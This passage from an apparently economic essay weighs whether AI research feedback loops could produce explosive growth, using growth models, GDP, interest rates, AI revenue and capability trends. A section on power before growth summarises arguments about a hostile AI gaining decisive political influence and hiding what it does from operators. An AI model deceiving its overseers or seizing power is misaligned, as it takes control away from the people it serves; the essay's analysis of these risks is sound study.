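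Li and colleagues show that if the exponent could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average wait for the singularity is infinite, even for someone certain that it will come. Knowing the exponent exactly wouldn't settle the date either, because improvements in their model arrive at random times. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, so a forecast that could be off by half with a year to go could still be off by half with a month to go.

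### When researchers outnumber the chips

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With λ = 1.40, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress about 16,000 times faster on the first day. This absurd result is a good reason to doubt that the equation holds for so much labour. The 17-month calculation leaves out this jump and starts from today's pace.

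The most obvious omission from this account of the research loop is computing power. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would each have a thousandth of the computing power. Clever researchers can choose better experiments, but at some point they would all be waiting for results, and research labour and computing power would then be complements.

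More efficient software doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose an improvement lets a company train the same model with a tenth of the computing power. The company can then run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but it can also train a leading model that is, in effect, ten times larger. If experiments must grow in step with the leading models to be informative, the company can run no more useful experiments than before. The limited data suggest that in this case software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power is much less of an obstacle. Researchers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, and nobody has shown how far this can go.

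### Generation time

In the idea production function, progress is also continuous, and each tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But a company has to design, train and test a system before that system can work on its successor. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether a singularity is possible. He begins with the continuous case. Economists usually make the growth rate proportional to a power of software quality, so growth either accelerates to a singularity, if the exponent is above zero, or doesn't accelerate at all. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the logarithm of quality, growth accelerates forever but never reaches infinity. With an exponent of 0.39, the growth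 rate doubles each time quality rises roughly sixfold. With the logarithm, quality has to rise from 10 to 100 to double the growth rate, then to 10,000 to double it again, and then to 100 million for a third doubling.

Ord considers this a narrow exception if progress is continuous, but it becomes the normal case when progress comes in separate generations. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so software quality is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are. A singularity would require infinitely many generations in a finite time.

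A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink quickly enough. If generations last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they take two months altogether. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit and there is no singularity. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity. A constant improvement of one unit of quality per generation is enough if the generation times have a finite total. Without a finite total, even very large improvements don't produce a singularity.

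The doubling time can be misleading here. Even if the generation time stays the same, the doubling time can fall towards zero because each generation improves by a larger factor than the last. Ord notes that monthly growth could rise from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and continue in this pattern forever without reaching a singularity, though people who saw those figures might conclude that one was approaching.

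### What a floor does to the curve

Generation times seem unlikely to approach zero. Some cycles take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the instructions and tools it works with, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving training takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. AI could shorten each of these times, but probably not below some minimum.

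To see the effect of a minimum generation time, suppose that each generation doubles software quality. The first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, until the generation time reaches the minimum.

| Shortest possible generation | Software quality after 19 months | Eventual speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite |
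| One week | 33,000 | 20 times the initial speed |
| One month | 512 | 4.5 times |
| Three months | 32 | 1.5 times |
| 4.5 months (no acceleration) | 16 | 1 |

A floor of one week still allows an enormous change, but a floor of three months, about the length of a long training run today, removes most of the acceleration. The floor therefore matters as much as the exponent, and no good estimate of it exists.

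In Ord's account, human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it slows as software approaches some limit. Apart from that last slowdown, this path resembles a transition between two growth modes. One feedback loop could look like a hyperbola during the transition and like a step afterwards, and both readings of history would describe part of it correctly.

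Growth returns to exponential only if each generation improves software by the same factor. If the factor keeps rising, so does the growth rate. Li and colleagues studied a version in which improvements take a fixed time to start helping with research. It has no singularity, but if r is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the logarithm of software quality eventually grows by 39 per cent every three months, so software quality itself grows far faster than any exponential.

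Progress could also be dangerously fast without a singularity. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, so that a decade of progress happens every year.

### Is the loop strong enough?

While people still do part of the research, the question is whether AI's contribution is large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it requires that

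return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 per cent rise in research effort. Both are estimated to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures how good AI is by combining the results of many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must at least double research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.

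The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period and a fourfold productivity gain by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

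They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and later points are probably worth more than earlier ones, because a system that can carry out a whole project saves more time than one that completes lines of code. The calculation is also very rough, because it relies on what staff say about their own productivity and because the estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

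Chan and colleagues make the strongest case for expecting an explosion. They agree that the threshold hasn't been crossed, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it, and that progress would accelerate radically after full automation if r stayed near its central estimates. The important disagreement is about the return to research. Chan and colleagues put it at 1.39, in which case full automation would push the loop well past the threshold. If it is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, full automation would leave the loop exactly on the threshold, and any shortage of computing power would then stop the acceleration. The estimate of 1 covers all research inputs together, including computing power, so the return to labour alone should be even lower.

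Forecasters are also divided. In a 2025 pilot study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave an 8 per cent chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, which could arrive without causing any acceleration.

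Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process could be explosive for a while, but even making it free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and consider them likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of its own development much more than others.

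### A fast loop in a slow economy

The table showing world output rising almost fivefold in four months assumes that better AI software immediately does more of everything people pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so software could improve explosively at programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while progress in nursing or construction remained slow. Ord similarly doubts that today's kinds of AI system would succeed, even with unlimited computing power, at work whose quality algorithms can't easily judge.

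Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, suggest a reason for such a gap. In their model, AI learns a task from data that firms generate by doing it. A core of closely related industries can automate quickly, because each produces data that the others can use, while people still do most of the work elsewhere. The rest of the economy starts to automate later if it gets little useful data from the core, or if the core is so productive that investing there is more profitable. If the capital stock is fixed, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. If capital can accumulate, growth still eventually becomes explosive, even with strong complementarity between tasks.

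The AI research loop is therefore abrupt in that it happens quickly, at least for software. Its growth rate can still follow the same equation throughout, and people inside an AI company could see it rising. World output won't necessarily accelerate as quickly. If robots, factories and data from other industries take decades to catch up, output growth could rise gradually for decades after software has improved a thousandfold. If they catch up within a few years, output growth will break sharply from its past path.

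In either case, it is hard to tell from world output when the change will begin, because the cause is in a sector too small to affect the total. An economy growing at 3 per cent on Roodman's hyperbola would reach only 3.07 per cent in 17 months. The software explosion could begin and end in that time, with only one annual growth figure in between.

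## Signs in total output, and why they may come late

The readings predict different growth rates, so early signs could show up there, but the growth rate is noisy. World growth in Roodman's data ranged from about −1 to 7 per cent a year between 1951 and 2019, and an acceleration could stay inside that range for decades.

### How growth would first change

If the world economy restarts on a hyperbola with B = 0.55 from growth of 3 per cent a year, growth will be about 3.6 per cent after ten years and 4.5 per cent after twenty. If actual growth typically differs from this path by 1.5 percentage points in any one year, a statistician fitting a straight line to the annual figures will need about 25 years of data before the upward slope is twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a trend seriously.

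If the growth rate instead returns to Roodman's fitted line within ten years, it rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year and meets the same standard in six or seven years. A new growth mode has almost no effect on total output until shortly before it takes over.

| | Restart | Return over ten years | New mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth after 5 years | 3.3% | 6.5% | 3% |
| Growth after 10 years | 3.6% | 10% | 3% |
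| Growth after 20 years | 4.5% | 22% | 3% |
| Time from 7% to 30% growth | 20 years | 16 years | 16 months |

(The last column assumes that the new mode arrives after the twenty years are up, doubles output every 2.3 weeks, as in one of Hanson's forecasts, and takes over as smoothly as industry did.)

Growth of 7 per cent is at the top of the range since 1951, so the last row shows roughly how much notice people would get if they waited for an unmistakable figure. A slower new mode could give more than 16 months' notice, but past transitions suggest that the change might still become visible less than ten years before it was largely complete.

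Productivity, or output per hour worked, should be a slightly better sign than total output. If world output growth rises from 3 to 3.6 per cent while population growth falls from 1 to 0.8 per cent, growth in output per person rises from 2 to 2.8 per cent. Its growth rate increases by 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for total output.

National figures may also move before the world total. If a country with a quarter of world output speeds up from 2 to 4 per cent growth, world growth rises by only half a percentage point. But one country's growth can also rise for many local reasons, such as a government spending spree.

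### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, looked for signs beyond the growth rate. He defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year, which is lower than the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth.

His tests come from a model in which "information capital", such as computers and software, improves quickly. If it can replace other inputs easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), it earns a growing share of income and the economy depends less on slow-growing labour. Since the economy can produce more information capital, growth then accelerates without limit. In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income, and after about 70 years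 it is too high to fit on his chart. Wages also rise rapidly, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

Nordhaus applied six tests to American data.

| Test | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
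| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Weakly positive |
| Hidden productivity growth | No broad acceleration outside information technology by 2014 | Negative |

The last test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers are improving faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should be getting unexplained productivity gains. Nordhaus found no general rise of this kind.

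He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products with fast productivity growth. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. This slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but the same effect reduces the weight of AI output in GDP as that output gets cheaper.

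Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future and concluded that the singularity was not near. At the recent pace, capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021. According to Futurism, an early version had seven indicators, of which two were positive. Newer data make two of his tests look slightly more favourable to an acceleration. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour received 53.0 per cent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. That leaves 47 per cent for capital, which at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year would reach 80 per cent in about 2097, so the new figure barely changes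 his date.

Productivity growth has also picked up, from 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2 per cent since late 2019. This measure adjusts only for hours worked, whereas Nordhaus's also adjusts for capital, so some of the improvement could come from workers having more equipment. The faster period also began three years before ChatGPT came out, and it includes the pandemic.

His tests are better at detecting a slow change than a fast one. The elasticity he measured describes how well past machines replaced workers, and AI that could do most jobs would raise it. The straight-line projections would also miss a sudden change. In the extreme example, AI does all AI research and firms use every improvement at once. If all the income from AI work goes to capital, capital's share of income rises from 47 to 48 per cent in the first year, then to 62 per cent in the next three months.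 The first change would be easy to dismiss, and official figures might not show the second until the explosion was nearly over.

### What interest rates could reveal

Growth statistics describe the past, but long-term interest rates depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in 30 years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If enough people think this way, lenders can demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The standard formula is

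real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption per person

Here θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

With θ = 1, the real rate on a 30-year loan should rise by about 1.1 points as soon as people expect a hyperbola restarting from 3 per cent, because growth would average 4.1 per cent over the loan's term. Actual growth would take nearly 17 years to reach 4.1 per cent. The rate on a ten-year loan would rise by only 0.3 points. If people instead expected growth to return to Roodman's line over ten years, the ten-year rate should rise by about 3.4 points, which would be much easier to see.

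An uncertain explosion has a smaller effect. Suppose people think there is a probability p that, within 30 years, they will be so rich that an extra dollar is nearly worthless. They will then pay a fraction p less for a bond that matures in 30 years, which raises its yield by

−ln(1 − p) / 30

This is 0.35 points a year for a 10 per cent chance and 2.3 points for a 50 per cent chance. The same formula applies if p is the chance that everyone will be dead, since a bond would be equally useless to its owner. Interest rates might therefore be an early sign of an AI catastrophe that never shows up in growth, but they wouldn't show which of the two outcomes investors expected.

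The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument about AI in 2023. They took low long-term real rates as evidence that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the next few decades.

A common objection is that investors may be wrong. Traders who expect an explosion can bet against long-term bonds, but they may lose money for years. They also need other investors to agree with them while money still matters, because winnings are of little use after an explosion and no use after extinction. This weakens the usual reason for trusting market prices, that someone would get rich by correcting them.

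Another objection is that consumption may not rise for everyone. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. The formula treats the whole population as one household that shares in the growth. If the gains are very unequal, it is unclear whether expected growth would raise or lower interest rates.

Even if investors are right and the gains are widely shared, other influences on interest rates could easily hide an effect of a third of a percentage point. *Daily Sabah's US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates (2026)* reports that the US Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, while tariffs and a war with Iran were pushing up prices. Corporate borrowing to build data centres can also raise real rates, whether or not the investment pays off. Higher rates in 2026 would therefore be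 poor evidence that investors expect explosive growth, while persistently low real rates on long-term, inflation-protected bonds would be better evidence that they don't.

### Growth in 2026

World growth shows no acceleration, and the International Monetary Fund expects it to slow to 3.1 per cent in 2026. This is consistent with a restart that has only just begun, or with a new mode that hasn't arrived. It fits much less well with an immediate return to Roodman's line, since growth would then be close to 7 per cent now.

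The latest American figures look more dramatic. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth between July and September at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, up from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. The economy actually grew by about 1.1 per cent during the quarter.

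The three preceding quarters were slower. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives annual rates of 0.2 per cent for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.2 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. The bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 2.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. Compounding these with the third quarter's 4.3 per cent gives growth of about 2.2 per cent over the year. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts average American growth since 1947 at 3.1 per cent.

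These figures settle a forecast from the end of 2025. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a 90 per cent chance that American output in the third quarter of 2026 would be no more than 3.5 per cent above its level a year earlier. Apart from the pandemic and the recovery, growth over the previous decade had been between 1.4 and 3.4 per cent. Lee was responding partly to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which GDP is "ballooning" by the holiday season of 2027. He reasoned that if anything like that was coming, signs of it should appear by late 2026.

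Lee's forecast was right by a wide margin. Given the three earlier quarters, he would have been wrong only if third-quarter growth had reached an annual rate of nearly 10 per cent, so ordinary revisions are unlikely to change the result.

But the outcome is only weak evidence about whether a takeoff is close. Suppose growth had a 95 per cent chance of staying under Lee's limit if no takeoff was near, and an 80 per cent chance if one was due in late 2027. Someone who had put the probability of such a takeoff at 20 per cent should now lower it to about 17 per cent. Anyone who expected growth to rise well before the takeoff should lower their estimate by more.

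### Spending on AI and gains from AI

AI can raise measured growth long before it makes anyone more productive. A company that spends $100 million on a data centre adds to GDP by paying builders and buying equipment from domestic suppliers, even if nobody ever uses the building. Productivity gains come later, if the data centre helps other firms produce more with the same workers and equipment.

The spending also adds less to GDP than it seems to. GDP excludes imports, so if $70 million of the $100 million goes on foreign chips and servers, the project adds only $30 million. Econbrowser notes that AI investment contributed a lot in the third quarter of 2026, but that its net effect was more modest because so much of the equipment was imported.

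The effect on growth also depends on the change in spending, rather than its level. According to Understanding AI, five big technology companies raised their capital spending from $241 billion in 2024 to more than $400 billion in 2025. The increase of roughly $160 billion is about half a per cent of a $30 trillion economy, before subtracting imports and construction in other countries. If the companies spent the same amount in 2026 as in 2025, their investment would add nothing to growth that year. Lee expected data centres to add only a fraction of a percentage point to growth.

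Investment was important to the third-quarter acceleration, though not all of it involved AI. The first official estimate, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), attributed the rise in investment mainly to equipment and inventories (goods that firms have produced or bought but not yet sold). dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) quotes Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, who expected growth in 2027 to rely increasingly on inventories and on investment in AI and defence.

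Revised price statistics also contributed. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mostly because the government had revised its software price data. With a lower estimated price, the same spending counts as more software and therefore as more real output, so measured growth can rise without any change in what firms spent.

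Productivity figures bear more directly on what AI is contributing. The Tribune reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, as output grew by 3.7 per cent and hours by 0.1 per cent. These figures are preliminary and came out before the revision to GDP. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.1 per cent, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) also records. That is slightly below the average since late 2019, so the strong quarter is not yet a new trend.

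Even the productivity figures mix the two effects, because a boom in equipment production can raise output per hour in the industries that make the equipment. A cleaner measure, suggested by Nordhaus's sixth test, is productivity growth in industries that use AI but don't produce it, after allowing for their extra equipment. If that growth rose for several years, it would be good evidence that AI was improving the economy, whereas high spending on data centres would mainly reflect investors' hopes.

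### Whether power could come before growth

Some people who worry about AI think the most important events could happen before economic growth changes at all.

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people should care about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may require different abilities and take different lengths of time. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, because both use an effect to predict its cause.

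Suppose AI good enough to accelerate growth appears in 2030, but companies need five years to build the robots and reorganise their work. Suppose also that more capable AI appears in 2033 and needs one year to gain decisive political or military influence. The point of no return then comes in 2034, a year before growth accelerates, even though the weaker AI appeared first.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the second delay could be shorter. Accelerating the whole economy means replacing many workers, so the AI has to be cheaper than they are, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction. Building factories and testing products takes years, but Cortés conquered Mexico in two. A hostile AI might only have to persuade those in power to ignore the small group warning about it, without conquering anything. Governments could also keep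 advanced AI for themselves during a cold war, which would keep growth low despite great progress.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, although the growth of world output didn't pick up until around 1850. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect. It shows that decisive advantages can arise while world growth is still slow. But the conquests took two centuries, and the conquered peoples had plenty of other evidence of them. Britain was also growing unusually fast by then, so a national growth figure could have been more informative than the world total.

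The million-dollar system is the more persuasive case because it doesn't rely on a historical analogy. New abilities often appear first in expensive systems, and GDP depends on how widely people use a technology. But the case still depends on AI gaining political power without much human help, and on governments failing to notice in time. High costs would also limit how many copies could run, making the system easier to contain.

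Christiano took the opposite view in a debate with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that slightly weaker AI would have almost as large an effect and would transform the economy first, so powerful AI would emerge in a world that was already changing dramatically.

Yudkowsky replied that a system can have nearly all of its successor's technology but almost none of its successor's effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but nowhere near 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to behave, but one that can hide everything may act. He also expected rules and institutions to keep growth on its usual path. For example, people can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would achieve little while approval takes months.

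Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select for useful animals. Companies do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more steadily. This is a reasonable account of commercial AI, but it doesn't give the same reason to expect smooth progress in the abilities that could bring about a point of no return. In the same argument, Christiano accepted that features of a technology which nobody is trying to improve often change rapidly. AI companies try to make their systems better at programming and answering questions, but not at deceiving their operators.

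Yudkowsky's evidence is also limited, because human evolution is a single case and was slow by economic standards. People with modern brains lived as foragers for most of their history, with hardly any economic growth. That supports his claim that output can lag far behind ability, but it doesn't show that AI would go from modest to overwhelming power in a short time. Regulation is also uneven. It can delay vaccines and driverless cars without stopping firms from using AI to write software, and some countries will have looser rules than others.

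Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the economy takes to absorb useful AI, and how long developers take to get from useful AI to AI that could seize power. Growth gives warning only if the economy takes less time than the developers. Christiano expected developers to take years, which would give fast-adopting industries a chance to expand. If the AI research loop instead got them there in 17 months, firms would have to adopt AI far faster than they adopted electricity or computers for the change to reach GDP in time.

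Ordinary growth can't settle the dispute in the meantime, because Yudkowsky expected growth to look normal until the end, and people who think AI will never matter much also expect normal growth. A clear acceleration would support Christiano's view, especially if it came from people using AI at work and lasted longer than a construction boom. The absence of one in 2026 is weak evidence against him, because he did not claim it would have begun by now.

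## Signs inside the AI sector

A small, fast-growing sector shows up in the make-up of output before it affects the total. If AI produces 0.1 per cent of output and triples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent, its share reaches 1 per cent in a little over two years and about 9 per cent roughly two years after that. People who track the make-up of output could therefore notice the change several years before people who track its growth rate.

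Hanson's growth modes begin with one sector outgrowing the rest of the economy, whereas hyperbolic growth of the whole economy doesn't require such a sector. But AI's rising share of the economy doesn't show that a new mode is coming, because railways and computers also outgrew the rest of the economy for decades before levelling off.

### What AI adds to American output

Official statistics don't report AI's share because they spread the industry across cloud computing, software, professional services and many other categories. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) combines the AI activity in these categories into an estimate for the United States. The Bank of Canada published it in June 2026 as a staff working paper, which doesn't represent the Bank's official position. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he wrote the paper in his academic roles.

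They imagine all of America's AI data centres and laboratories on an island. The island imports electricity and human labour, and exports its AI models' answers. Training a new model counts as investment. "AI GDP" is what the island produces minus what it imports.

The estimate starts with projections of how much electricity the data centres use. Korinek and McKelvey use these and the chips' specifications to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply by the price of renting each kind of chip. They assume that half of the computing goes on research and training and half on serving users, and that companies charge users 1.5 times what the computing costs. Finally, they subtract the cost of electricity and wages.

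| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 37 | 90 | 219 |
| AI GDP | 42 | 102 | 251 |
| AI GDP adjusted for quality, in 2023 prices | 42 | 1,132 | 31,213 |

AI GDP grew by about 145 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Its share of the economy rose from roughly 0.15 per cent in 2023 to about 0.8 per cent in 2025, when the economy was $30 trillion. A new growth mode would also begin as a small, fast-growing share of the economy.

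The steadiness of the growth is less informative, because the method smooths it by treating the rental price of each kind of chip, the split between training and use, and the mark-up as constant. An alternative estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, shows a clear slowdown, with spending on AI computing growing 3.9-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025.

The last row of the table shows an estimate of how much AI the money bought. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the price per token at a given level of ability fell by about 97 per cent a year. But answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the effective price fell by only about 94 per cent a year. After this adjustment and a smaller one for training, AI GDP grew 27-fold in 2024 and nearly 28-fold in 2025.

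At 2023 prices, the 2025 total would about equal the output of the whole American economy, though nobody would have paid that much for it. Korinek and McKelvey also caution that better test scores may not bring equal economic gains. They estimate that if all the improvement had carried through to final output, American growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, and they treat these figures as an upper bound.

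They expect this to change if AI becomes good enough to replace workers across the economy. Buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model, so the price might stop falling. Growth in AI capacity would begin to count in GDP, possibly abruptly. If AI prices stop falling, that could be a sign of this change, although a chip shortage could have the same effect. According to its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic already pays "significantly more" for computing on short-term contracts than under its long-term deals (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

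### Revenue and the threefold threshold

In the simplest model, where AI adds to human output, the economy fails the four-year test only if AI output grows more than about threefold a year. AI GDP is growing more slowly than that, but the revenue of the two best-known AI companies is growing faster.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, almost 12 times the 2024 figure, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was nearly three times that of a year earlier.

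| Measure | Latest growth over a year | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| American AI GDP, 2025 | 2.4-fold | Steady |
| World spending on AI computing, 2025 | 2.7-fold | Slowing |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 3-fold | Speeding up |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold | Slowing |
| Both companies' revenue, third quarter of 2026 | More than 5-fold | Unclear |
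| American AI GDP adjusted for quality, 2025 | Nearly 28-fold | Steady |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Its "run rate", typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026), was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in early April, more than $47 billion in May and $81 billion on 31 October (EconoTimes, 2026). Over a whole year, the run rate would grow about 90-fold at its early 2026 pace, but only roughly threefold at its pace from May to October. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026).

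Even if AI output is more than tripling each year today, the economy could still pass the four-year test, because the result depends on how fast AI output grows when it is nearly as large as the rest of the economy. If AI GDP keeps growing 2.4-fold a year and the rest of the economy grows by 5 per cent a year including inflation, AI will produce half of American output by about 2031. The economy would then pass the test comfortably. But such a large sector probably could not keep growing that fast.

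Revenue is also an imperfect measure of AI output. A price cut lowers revenue without reducing the work AI does. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue. Without them, growth would have been 52 per cent instead of 47. Free users pay nothing, and the work AI systems do inside the company to develop the next model brings in no revenue, although the research loop depends on it.

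Other errors make the sector appear to grow faster than it does. A company can gain revenue by taking customers from a rival. Adding up revenues can also count the same work twice. If a software firm pays Anthropic $60 for AI and sells a product built on it for $100, the two firms' revenues total $160, but the final customer paid only $100.

Companies also calculate revenue differently. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had put it at nearly $70 billion, a difference almost as large as a quarter's growth.

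### One change of pace in capability

Revenue can grow quickly just because more people start using AI. If AI is speeding up AI research, the systems should also improve at an increasing rate.

According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. This looks like a step up in pace followed by steady growth, with no sign so far of further acceleration.

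A steady rise in points can still mean very fast progress. If 4.5 points always correspond to a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a ninefold annual gain. That is exponential growth, however, and hyperbolic growth would require the index to gain more points each year. A change in the index's pace could also partly reflect which tests it includes.

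METR uses a more concrete measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Because these periods overlap, the pattern could come from either a doubling time that keeps shrinking or a single speed-up around 2024.

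Later estimates of the doubling time are, if anything, longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts it at 4.2 months on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also puts it at roughly four months. Because the methods differ, it is hard to tell whether progress has slowed since January.

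METR's tasks are also no longer hard enough to measure the most capable models. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A change to METR's method in March had lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Time horizons therefore show a past step up in pace, but they can't show whether progress has accelerated since the spring.

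Even with better tasks, a rapidly growing time horizon wouldn't necessarily mean an explosion in ability. A model with a 4 per cent chance of ruining a task in each hour of work has an even chance of finishing a task of about 17 hours, which is its time horizon. Halving the hourly chance of failure to 2 per cent doubles the horizon to about 34 hours. A model that learned to correct all its mistakes would have an infinite horizon on these tasks, but its abilities would still be finite.

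### How much of the research AI does

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at over 80 per cent, up from low single digits before February 2025.

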